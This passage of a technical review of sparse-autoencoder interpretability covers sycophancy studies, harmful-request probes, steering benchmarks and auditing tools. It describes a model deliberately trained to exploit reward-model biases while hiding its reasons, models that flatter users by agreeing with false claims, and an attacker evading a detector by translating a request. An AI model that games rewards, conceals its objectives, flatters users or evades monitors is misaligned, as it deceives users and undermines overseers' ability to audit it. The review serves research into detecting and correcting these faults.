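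Sun and colleagues conclude that the presence of an addressee elicits sycophancy, whoever the addressee is. Their experiment supports the claim about identity better than the claim about presence. It put different names in the same slot of the same chat format, but it had no version with an empty slot or nobody to reply to, so the case for presence depends on the steering results.

Shapira and colleagues tested more directly whether the audience matters, using four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They told each model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. A user's false claim swayed the models by a similar amount in both cases. False claims from other sources also swayed the models, and did so more strongly when the source seemed reliable.

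This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models agree to please the person reading. But it covers only factual questions, where the addressivity latents also did least to reduce sycophancy. Someone describing a family quarrel wants a different sort of answer, and the presence of a listener may matter more there. The grader condition also still contained a prompt addressed to the model, so it removed the user as a reader but left the exchange just as much like a conversation.

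The John experiment also suggests that sycophancy can arise before training on human preferences, the stage researchers often blame for it. Fine-tuning on example conversations raised validation from 0.04 to 0.45 before any preference training, though it barely changed answer-flipping in the 9-billion-parameter model. In Tulu 3, a separate family of models built on Llama, preference training cut answer-flipping from 60% to 38% but made the model change sides in debates after an average of 1.0 turns instead of 2.7. Preference training can therefore appear to reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on the benchmark.

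### OpenAI's search for the cause of undesirable validation

OpenAI's work on undesirable validation started from bad answers rather than a theory of their cause. Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied attribution to the 148 pairs of good and bad answers described earlier and shortlisted 100 latents. They then suppressed each latent in the faulty model, strengthened it in a well-behaved one, and used a language model to grade the results.

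Many of the 100 latents worked in at least one of these tests, with effects outside the typical range for random latents. The suppression test is more useful for repair because it starts from a model that already has the fault. The Claude 3 Sonnet demonstration did not include this test.

The "provocative" latent had the strongest effect in creating the problem. Its link to excessive validation is odd, because steering with it produced aggressive text rather than flattery. The words most closely aligned with its direction include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". The bad answers may have endorsed users' beliefs in dramatic language. If so, suppressing the latent might make the language calmer without making the model less willing to agree, and a grader might still score the calmer answer as an improvement.

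Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't report how the steered models responded to users whose beliefs deserved support. A model that had become colder towards everyone could have received the same grades.

### Less sycophantic or more disagreeable

The same question applies to Sun and colleagues' work, because their main tests all reward disagreement. The answer-flipping test counts correct answers that become wrong, but not wrong answers that become right. Every poster in the AITA set was at fault, so a model that condemned everyone would do well. In the debates, a model that never changed its mind would get a perfect score. The general tests of chat quality weren't designed to check whether a model accepts a valid correction.

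*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows what such tests can miss. Buchan gave Llama 3 8B both sides of 25 topics, such as "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse, each phrased as a friend's remark in a casual chat. On seven topics, the model usually agreed with both sides, with an average agreement rate of 93%. Buchan then steered the model with the difference between its average activations when disagreeing and when agreeing.

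Agreement on those seven topics fell by 89%. On questions of settled fact, agreement with false statements was already close to zero and stayed there, so a standard test would have shown no harm. But agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell, by 14% in one of Buchan's analyses and 20% in another. With a neutral prompt and weaker steering, that agreement fell from 100% to 70%. Steering reduced sycophancy much more than honest agreement, so it didn't simply make the model contrary, but its effect wasn't specific to sycophancy. Without any steering, the neutral prompt had cut agreement on the sycophantic topics from 93% to 5%.

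A model also needs to be able to change its mind. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both how often models abandoned right answers and how often they corrected wrong ones after a user asked "Are you sure?". If a is the model's initial accuracy, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects, the objection changes accuracy by

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak.

With replies limited to 96 tokens, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model had k = 8.4% and c = 12.3%, and accuracy fell slightly. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, c rose to 43.2%, k rose only to 13.6%, and accuracy increased by 5.7 points. The shorter limit had mostly hidden the model's ability to correct itself. Sun and colleagues asked their models to answer "as concisely as possible", which may have hidden the same ability.

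It couldn't have offset Gemma's losses, though. With a = 71.5% and k = 75.5%, the model lost about 54 points of accuracy, and correcting every wrong answer would have gained back only 28.5. Its answer-flipping was therefore a serious fault whatever the value of c. But without c, we can't tell whether downward steering made Gemma better at distinguishing good objections from bad ones or just slightly less likely to change its answer after any objection.

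Lee's own steering experiment gives reason to suspect stubbornness. In the same Qwen model, steering along one direction reduced the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy didn't change. Lee read the answers without letting the model reason first, so the trade-off might be less severe with full replies.

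Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, also found the trade-off in training. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking dataset to resist unsupported objections. The share of right answers it abandoned fell by 33 points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected when shown real evidence also fell, by about 50 points. Similarly, *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of users' valid corrections.

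Ma and colleagues then looked for the parts of four models that were most involved in giving way to pressure and in accepting evidence. On one dataset, between 32 and 45 of the top 50 neurons for the first behaviour were also among the top 50 for the second. The steering directions for the two behaviours had a cosine similarity of around 0.6. Shapira and colleagues found a similar overlap in weights. Pruning the weights behind factual sycophancy also made their models less responsive to experts, reference works and tool results, including when those sources were right. Of two frontier models, the one that deferred less to users also deferred less to credible sources. When a user suggested a different answer, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When a credible source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%.

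These overlaps seem to conflict with the separate directions that Vennemeyer and colleagues found for sycophantic and genuine agreement, probably because the studies compared different things. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' main test, the model could already answer correctly, so it could agree with a correct user without changing its answer. Accepting new evidence and giving way to pressure both involve changing an answer. A model could represent true and false claims differently and still use many of the same mechanisms whenever it revises an answer.

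Ma and colleagues tried to separate the two by removing from each steering direction the part it shared with the other. This increased the number of settings that improved the response to evidence without increasing surrender to pressure, but only from 5 to 10 out of 36. They suggest that sparse features might separate the behaviours more cleanly than neurons do, and Buchan leaves open whether SAE latents would pass the two-sided test. A good first test would be to apply the same downward steering of the addressivity latents to questions that Gemma first gets wrong, have the user supply the right answer with evidence, and count how often the model accepts it.

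## Comparing the method with simpler tools

In Buchan's sycophancy experiment, a neutral prompt nearly eliminated the unwanted agreement without any steering. Changing a prompt is much easier than working with the model's activations, so anyone debugging a model with an SAE should ask whether a simpler tool could do the same job.

| Job | What an SAE offers | Simpler tools |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a failure | latents that fire when it happens | a linear probe, or asking a language model |
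| Steering the model | latents to clamp or add | a prompt, fine-tuning, or a steering vector |
| Investigating an unexplained failure | active latents to read | searching the training data, or questioning the model |

How much work an SAE takes depends on the model. Someone working on a Gemma model can download SAEs and their labels for free, but a company with its own model has to train and label the SAEs first. Most of the simpler tools don't need this preparation, though a linear probe or steering vector needs labelled examples, so the engineer has to know what to look for.

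### Detecting harmful requests

The question-mark latent came from a 2025 project in which Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. A prompt counted as harmful even if its jailbreak made the model comply.

The researchers expected SAEs to help detect unfamiliar jailbreaks. A linear probe gives a weight to every number in the activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training prompts. A sparse probe is less likely to do this because it uses only a few SAE latents. If those latents represented things like danger and violence, the probe should also work on attacks that were not in its training data.

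The researchers used 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 similar ones for validation. The harmful prompts included four jailbreaks, among them role-plays and an optimised string of text. For the out-of-distribution test, they used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with the two jailbreaks they had held out.

They measured performance with AUROC, another name for the AUC used for the hallucination detectors. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

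The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. The best single latent did much worse and couldn't fit even the training prompts. Probes with five or more latents came close to the linear probe on familiar prompts, and about 20 latents were enough to fit the training data. But these sparse probes did clearly worse on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap.

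Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. This lowered the score by only about 0.002 on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar prompts it lowered the score by 0.048 with the original SAEs and 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones. The SAEs had evidently discarded some information that helps to recognise harmful intent in new settings, and no choice of latents could recover it.

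### Why the latents did worse

Smith and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Harmful intent may depend on many concepts, or on the labellers' judgment, in which case even a perfect SAE couldn't represent it with a few latents. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts poorly or missed some of them. Some latents may also represent accidental differences between the datasets, and a sparse probe could end up using those. They guess that several of these explanations are true. Better SAEs would help if the concepts are missing or poorly learned, but not if harmful intent is too complicated to represent with a few latents.

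Samuel Marks, first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, disagreed with this interpretation of the experiment. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better sparse probes, because the experiment mainly tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts. He thought a fairer test would let people read the latents and decide which ones the probe could use.

The probing results were one reason Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of basic SAE research for the time being. Another was that other groups had also reported poor results when they used SAEs for probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and the few successes seemed to involve niche or contrived tasks. The team speculated that the field had invested too much in SAE research, and turned to comparing versions of models, studying models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpreting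 reasoning models.

They didn't abandon SAEs, and said they were particularly excited about using them for exploratory debugging of mysterious failures. The release of Gemma Scope 2 later that year is consistent with this.

### The comparison on 113 datasets

One task can't show how often SAEs help. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying whether a headline had appeared on the front page. The researchers used the base version of Gemma 2 9B, not the chat version, and repeated their main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

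They also looked for conditions in which SAEs might have an advantage. They trained probes on as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, flipped up to half of the training labels, and tested on prompts of a different kind from the training data.

For the first two conditions, they imitated an engineer choosing a tool. They trained five kinds of ordinary probe, picked the best one on validation data and measured its performance on test data. Then they added SAE probes to the options and repeated the process. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. In the harder conditions, they picked SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, but the average still didn't improve. Evidently, an SAE probe that looked best on validation data was often no better than the ordinary probe on new data.

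On average, an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression, a standard linear probe, either when labels were flipped or when test prompts were unfamiliar. The two were compared directly because the validation data would be misleading under these conditions.

One of the researchers' latents shows how a sparse probe can fail on unfamiliar data. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations of the same sentences. The latent was labeled "mentions of living rooms", but didn't fire on the French phrase at all. If a latent for harmful requests had the same limitation, an attacker could evade detection by translating the request.

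Kantamneni and colleagues also ran a test close to the one Marks wanted. For three tasks, they asked a language model to rank the top eight latents by relevance, based on their labels. Dropping the least relevant latents raised AUC on unfamiliar prompts by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, while the third task seemed to need all eight. These gains were much smaller than the drop in performance from familiar to unfamiliar prompts, so irrelevant latents weren't the main cause of that drop.

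The choice of baseline can also change the result. SAE probes beat an ordinary probe on 2.2% of datasets when both read only the last token. Letting the SAE probes use each latent's maximum over the whole prompt raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probe could learn which tokens to read. RAGLens, the hallucination detector described earlier, also uses each latent's maximum, so it would be worth comparing with an ordinary probe that learns which tokens to read.

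### Cheap detectors and false alarms

Linear probes also take little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a probe reading every layer of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while the model itself needs tens of billions. The paper also reports that linear probes were about as robust as fine-tuned classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

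A sparse probe can run with similarly little compute. A JumpReLU SAE calculates each latent separately, so a detector that uses 20 latents doesn't need to calculate the rest. The extra work is in training the SAE and finding the right latents.

But a detector with a near-perfect AUROC can still make a poor alarm. AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks the prompts in a dataset, while an alarm needs a fixed threshold. Suppose a probe scores harmless prompts 0.1 and harmful ones 0.4 in one dataset, but 0.6 and 0.9 in another. Its AUROC is 1.0 on both, but a threshold of 0.3 works perfectly on the first and flags every prompt in the second.

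*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset didn't transfer to another. On an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. An engineer should measure false alarms on their own traffic, whether the detector uses latents or a linear probe. A linear probe is still the sensible first choice if labelled examples are available.

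### Steering towards a named concept

Linear probes are much less useful for steering. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods for detection and steering in Gemma 2 chat models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. At each of two layers per model, it used 500 concepts taken from the labels of Gemma Scope latents. Each method had to detect these concepts in text and make the model include them in its answers to ordinary instructions.

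A language model gave each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean,

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

or zero if any of the three scores was zero. An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. A fluent, relevant answer that leaves out the concept gets zero.

The table shows average results for some of the methods. Difference-in-means is the steering vector that CAA uses. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, the researchers' own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

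| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

Prompting was by far the best way to steer. The SAE latents were much less effective than fine-tuning but better than the linear probe's direction. Good detection didn't guarantee influence on the output, as was also the case with latents ranked only by how they fire.

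Difference-in-means also beat the SAEs, but by much less than prompting did. On the later layer of the larger model, difference-in-means scored 0.158 and the SAEs scored 0.140. If an engineer needs to steer without a prompt, choosing a good layer and steering strength may matter more than choosing between these two methods.

Selecting latents with labelled examples largely fixed the SAEs' poor detection but slightly lowered their steering score. Even then, the SAEs detected concepts only marginally better than a classifier that counted words. Many of the concepts must therefore have been easy to recognise from particular words, so this is a limited test of how well SAEs detect something like harmful intent.

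Taking the concepts from SAE labels can penalise SAEs for bad labels, even though it might seem to favour them. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". In a test like AxBench, this latent would score badly if it made the model write about Italy instead of researchers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels partly explain their result.

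### What the reply changed

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen published a reply titled *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*. They used the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model and kept AxBench's scoring formula, but matched latents with labels differently.

The researchers took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they checked how well the latent's activity predicted which posts had that tag. They discarded tags that were rare and latents that had little direct effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches.

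Steering with these latents on several forums scored about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, which was around 0.6 for this model. AxBench's own SAE scores for the model had been below 0.2. Prompting still did better, so the title's claim holds against some baselines but not against the simplest one.

The improvement seems to come mainly from how Jørgensen and Hansen chose the latents and labels. When they tested 100 random latents with the original Neuronpedia labels, the scores were close to AxBench's. The latents their method selected scored higher than random ones, even with the original labels. Using sparser SAEs made little difference, and removing latents with little effect on the output helped only modestly.

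Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate strength for each latent, and they say that AxBench used one strength for all of them. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for each concept in AxBench, so the choice of strengths is unlikely to explain the reversal.

The new concepts were also easier. Prompting scored higher on them too, possibly because the model understood the simpler labels better. Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on their concepts but took the LoRA scores from AxBench, so LoRA might also have improved on the new concepts. They argue that easier labels can't fully explain steering's improvement, because steering nearly caught up with prompting on the score for including the concept. The remaining gap in the overall score therefore probably comes from steered answers being less fluent or following instructions less well. They describe steering as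 "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in production.

AxBench found that an engineer usually can't pick a concept from a list of labels and expect the matching latent to steer the model towards it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen showed that some latents steer well when people use labelled data to find them. But an engineer with labelled data can also compute a difference-in-means vector directly, and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't test one on their concepts.

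Neither study tested jailbreaks, hallucinations or sycophancy. Making a model mention baseball is different from making it refuse a disguised request, because the attacker's text then competes with the developer's prompt. The most relevant comparison for jailbreaks is in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, where CC-Delta beat an ordinary steering vector on all four models but, on one of them, lost to a short reminder in the prompt.

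### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

Detection and steering both require the engineer to know which concept matters. In a real investigation, the engineer may only know that the model is behaving strangely. In 2025, Marks and other researchers at Anthropic created an auditing game to test this kind of investigation.

Researchers gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective, which was to score well with the reward models that rate answers during training. They first trained it on fake documents about an invented Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 biases, such as rating recipes higher if they include chocolate and rating answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases while hiding its reasons. An auditor succeeds by discovering that the model's odd habits all exploit known errors in reward models.

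Some interpretability tools helped auditors win, but Marks later said that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning, was also a good baseline. An auditor can find the fake study by searching the training data for "reward model", without looking at activations.

Later experiments with automated auditors suggested that the SAEs contributed even less. The auditors could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the fake documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the SAE may have been a complicated way to search the data.

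However, searching the training data requires access to it, which a company investigating a downloaded Gemma model usually lacks. The company would need to find the cause from the model's behaviour or activations instead.

### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to make activations easier to read by translating them into ordinary text. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser V turns an activation h into a short written explanation, and the reconstructor R turns that explanation back into an activation. Training minimises

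L = ‖h − R(V(h))‖².

This resembles the reconstruction part of an SAE's loss, but the NLA has to compress the activation into text instead of a short list of active latents. The researchers first train the two parts on summaries written by Claude, so that the explanations begin as readable English, and then use reinforcement learning to improve the reconstruction. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

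The method helped researchers investigate a real bug in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's explanations mentioned Russian well before the first obvious clue in the prompt, the word "vodka". The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

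In another case, the model was given a calculator tool that returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's text suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph supported this explanation, because latents for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool returned anything. An engineer can similarly read the NLA's text for ideas and then test them with latents.

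The researchers also repeated the auditing game, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. They trained both the NLA and the SAE on generic text, without the fake documents. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of games. Without an NLA, they won fewer than 3% of games, even with other interpretability tools.

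SAEs didn't reliably improve the results in any version of the game. They had latents for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them. Searching the training data still worked well. When auditors could search only the early data, which contained the fake study, they found the study easily, and the NLA gave them no further advantage. They did worse when they could search all the training data because they tended to search the later stages first.

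An auditor with an NLA and no training data still failed in at least 85% of games. The NLA also started as a copy of the model trained on the fake documents, so it may have used information that the SAE lacked. Its success also depended on the layer, since the output of NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models.

NLA explanations can also be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial number of false claims about the text the model had been reading, and further training didn't make them rarer. For example, an explanation might get the general topic right but name a historical document that the text never mentions. The researchers trust broad themes more than details, especially when the same theme appears at several tokens. An SAE latent can have a misleading label, but its activity is a simple calculation from the model's activation, which leaves less room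 for invented details.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. Training one for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, not counting the first stage on summaries. An NLA also generates about 500 tokens for every activation it explains, which makes it impractical for monitoring or for reading long transcripts in full. An SAE can process every token and identify the few worth explaining.

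### Finding what nobody thought to label

A linear probe is trained to detect only what its labels mark, whereas an SAE can reveal something researchers weren't looking for, as it did with the question-mark latent.

Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar case in a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, but its activations often didn't match the labels. Three language models then classified 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the dataset's label for about a quarter of them. On sentences with apparently wrong labels, the single latent was much more accurate than a linear probe trained on the dataset's labels. The SAE was trained without those labels, so their errors couldn't affect it.

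Even here, the simpler linear probe could have exposed the problem, because it also disagreed with many of the faulty labels and researchers could have read those sentences. In another dataset, which contained text by people and by ChatGPT, a latent for punctuation showed that ChatGPT's texts ended with a full stop more often. The researchers later found the same pattern by running a linear probe over ordinary web text and looking at the tokens that activated it most.

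The SAE was more convenient because its latents already had labels and examples. It can also separate several patterns in the data, while a probe combines them into one score. If two groups of texts differ in punctuation, length and topic, the texts that score highest on a probe may show only the most obvious difference.

Another reason to use SAEs, according to Marks, is that the data needed to isolate a failure may be hard to collect. If users in a dataset are always right, a model that repeats their opinions gives the same answers as one that works out the truth. A linear probe trained on those answers can't learn the difference. But a person reading the SAE's latents might be able to tell a latent for the user's opinion from one for the fact itself.

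*Sparse Feature Circuits* demonstrated this approach on a classifier that used gender to predict people's professions, and removed latents related to gender without needing labelled data that separated gender from profession. However, Marks notes that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

Another researcher in the same discussion doubted that the problem would arise often, since people could work on collecting better data instead. For sycophancy on factual questions, researchers have done this by including users who are right and users who are wrong. This approach would be much harder for questions researchers can't answer, because they wouldn't know which users were right.

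## How a feature diagnosis can mislead

An SAE can reveal a cause that nobody thought to look for, but only if its latents represent the concepts they seem to represent. Common faults in SAEs can lead an engineer to blame the wrong concept for a failure or to rule out the right one. The engineer can check for signs of most of these faults before trying to fix the failure.

### Labels that describe the input but not the effect

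A latent's label comes from the texts that activate it, so the label may not describe how the latent affects the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* scored latents in two Gemma 2 models separately on what activates them and on how they affect the output. Both scores use a list of the 20 output tokens that the latent's direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent promotes a token from the list.

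Latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. One latent at layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if completing the phrase "primary school". A latent at layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it made the model write about hair.

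Input scores were highest in the first half of the network, and output scores were highest in the last third. Both scores were low in the middle layers, where much of the research on jailbreaks and sycophancy is done. A low output score there doesn't prove that a latent has no effect, because later layers may turn its activity into something other than the listed tokens.

One remedy is to test a latent's effect before relying on its label. On AxBench, dropping latents with low output scores raised the steering score at one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma from 0.293 to 0.546. The unfiltered latents already scored above the 0.191 that AxBench reported for SAEs, so the filter explains only part of the improvement over that figure. The filter also doesn't help an engineer who needs a concept whose latent it discards.

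A single steering test can still be misleading. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied a latent in a small Qwen model whose top examples were statements about being an AI. Without steering, the model said it was an AI in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strengthening the latent to the highest level tested removed these disclaimers completely, although it should have preserved them if the latent's label described its effect. At half that strength, the model sometimes answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, but only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. The result was cleaner for a similar latent in Gemma, where suppressing the latent replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we".

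An engineer can catch this by steering at several strengths in both directions and reading the answers. An effect that reverses as the strength increases suggests that the label is incomplete or the model is breaking down. Breakdown explained a similar curve for another latent. These switches may be rare. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen checked the 50 top-ranked Qwen latents and found no other coherent case, partly because steering strong enough to change the model's style had usually already damaged its text.

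### Splitting and absorption

Penalising active latents encourages an SAE to combine concepts that occur together. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) illustrate this with pets in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. If the penalty is 0.3 per active latent and the activation for a text about a dog contains a "pet" direction and a "dog" direction, an SAE with a latent for each incurs a penalty of 0.6. A single latent whose direction is the sum of the two can reconstruct the same activation with a penalty of 0.3. With room for only two latents, the SAE does best with one for pet dogs and one for pet cats, so no latent fires on all pets, a result called splitting.

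In absorption, the general latent still exists but stays inactive on examples that a more specific latent covers. Peng and colleagues measured this in SAEs for a Gemini embedding model, which turns a text into a single list of numbers. They looked for latents that detect the first letters of words. The table gives the share of matching words on which each latent fired.

| Latents in the SAE | "a-" latent on "ab-" words | "a-" latent on "ap-" words | "a-" latent on "as-" words | "ab-" latent on "ab-" words |
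|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% | – |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% | 87% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% | 75% |

In the middle-sized SAE, the general latent misses most of these words because more specific latents fire on them instead. The direction of the SAE's "ab-" latent also combines both concepts, with a weight of 0.85 on "ab-" and 0.36 on "a-" in general. Ablating that latent would therefore remove part of the general concept too, so an engineer could overestimate how much the specific one matters.

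Absorption could lead to the wrong explanation of a jailbreak. Suppose a general latent for harmful requests stays inactive on a disguised request for a phishing email, while a phishing latent is active. An engineer who checks only the general latent would conclude that the model hadn't represented the request as harmful. But the phishing latent may carry that information, in which case the failure occurs at a later step.

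An engineer can look for absorption by testing a latent on new texts that clearly fit its label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) automated this test for an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. For each latent tested, a language model read texts that activated it and wrote ten similar ones, and the researchers counted how many of the new texts also activated it. Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those activated on at most a fifth.

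People judged 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of other real examples, so the texts themselves don't explain the failures. Tian and colleagues had already excluded about four fifths of the latents, because they fired too rarely or needed more context than the test supplied, and the result may not hold for those. They treat absorption as one cause of the failures but didn't measure how many it explains.

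Splitting is easier to notice because several latents have nearly the same label, each fires on only some of the relevant texts, and ablating any one of them has little effect. The remedy is to test them as a group. Liu and colleagues found that latents whose directions resemble a probe's direction for the behaviour tend to be similarly effective for steering, and they suggest adding these split latents to the ones chosen by score.

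Another remedy for both faults is to use an SAE that allows more active latents. When Peng and colleagues allowed their smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the dip in detecting "a-" words disappeared. Gemma Scope 2 includes less sparse SAEs, so an engineer can use one to check a suspicious reading without training a new SAE.

### Concepts that the SAE doesn't contain

An SAE has limited room, and training fills it mostly with common concepts. Peng and colleagues give a condition under which an SAE must recover a concept. If pᵢ is the concept's frequency and the SAE has m latents, the condition is

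pᵢ ≥ C × (total frequency of all concepts rarer than the m-th most common),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on the SAE's size. For example, if C were 1 and the rarer concepts had a combined frequency of 2%, the guarantee would cover only concepts found in at least 2% of texts. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more concepts than the condition guarantees, but common concepts still have the advantage. A concept that matters only in an unusual jailbreak may be too rare to get its own latent.

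Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test showed that a good reconstruction score doesn't rule this out. An SAE's reconstruction error is also partly predictable. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) cites earlier research that could predict substantial parts of the error from the original activation.

The clearest sign of a missing concept is that a linear probe detects it in the activation but no small group of latents does. The engineer can then train the same probe on the SAE's reconstruction. If the probe still works, the concept is probably spread across many latents. If it does much worse, as happened with unfamiliar harmful prompts in the Google DeepMind experiment, some of the information is in the reconstruction error. In an attribution graph, the sign is important paths that lead back to error nodes. Such paths stopped Chen and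 Lindsey from explaining their variant of the bomb jailbreak.

A wider SAE, or one fine-tuned on texts like those in which the failure occurs, may contain the missing concept. If neither does, the engineer can still detect the failure with the probe or intervene with a steering vector. Both work on the whole activation, including the part the SAE lost, but they don't show which concepts are involved.

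### Different SAEs, different latents

SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different latents, even if only their random starting values differ. An explanation based on one SAE may therefore include latents that another lacks.

To measure how much SAEs differ when the training data changes, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match, depending on the pair of collections, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard way of finding directions without requiring sparsity. The researchers see the higher match rate as evidence that SAEs find real structure. But even the most similar pair left about 41% of latents unmatched, so an engineer can't assume that a particular latent would appear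 in another SAE.

Two latents with matching directions can also behave differently. In the middle-sized SAE in the table above, the "a-" latent still pointed almost entirely in the "a-" direction, although it had stopped firing on most of the words. An engineer comparing two latents should therefore check when they fire as well as their directions.

Gemma Scope 2 makes a rough version of this check easy because it includes SAEs of different widths for the same layer. If a latent seems to cause sycophancy, the engineer can look for a match in another SAE and repeat the ablation there. A latent without a match may still be useful for steering, but it is weaker evidence about how the model works.

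### Small changes to the prompt

Even with a single SAE, the list of active latents can depend on a prompt's exact wording. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) had a language model replace one word in a short text with a synonym. They compared the most active latents before and after the change, in SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and one Llama 3 model. Only 66% to 73% of these latents remained among the most active.

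The individual latents tracked were more stable, and none switched on or off. However, they were chosen from the most and least active latents on the original text, which are the hardest to switch, so this is limited evidence that other latents are stable. Deliberate attacks had a much larger effect. Changing one well-chosen token could switch off most of the selected latents, even though a linear probe on the model's own activations still detected the topic.

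Some change in the active latents is reasonable when a prompt is paraphrased, since synonyms differ slightly in meaning. But an explanation of a failure shouldn't depend on a latent that disappears when the user writes "large" instead of "big". An explanation that has to change with every paraphrase is probably describing the wording. An engineer can write several paraphrases that still cause the failure and focus on the latents that are active in most of them.

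### Side effects of steering

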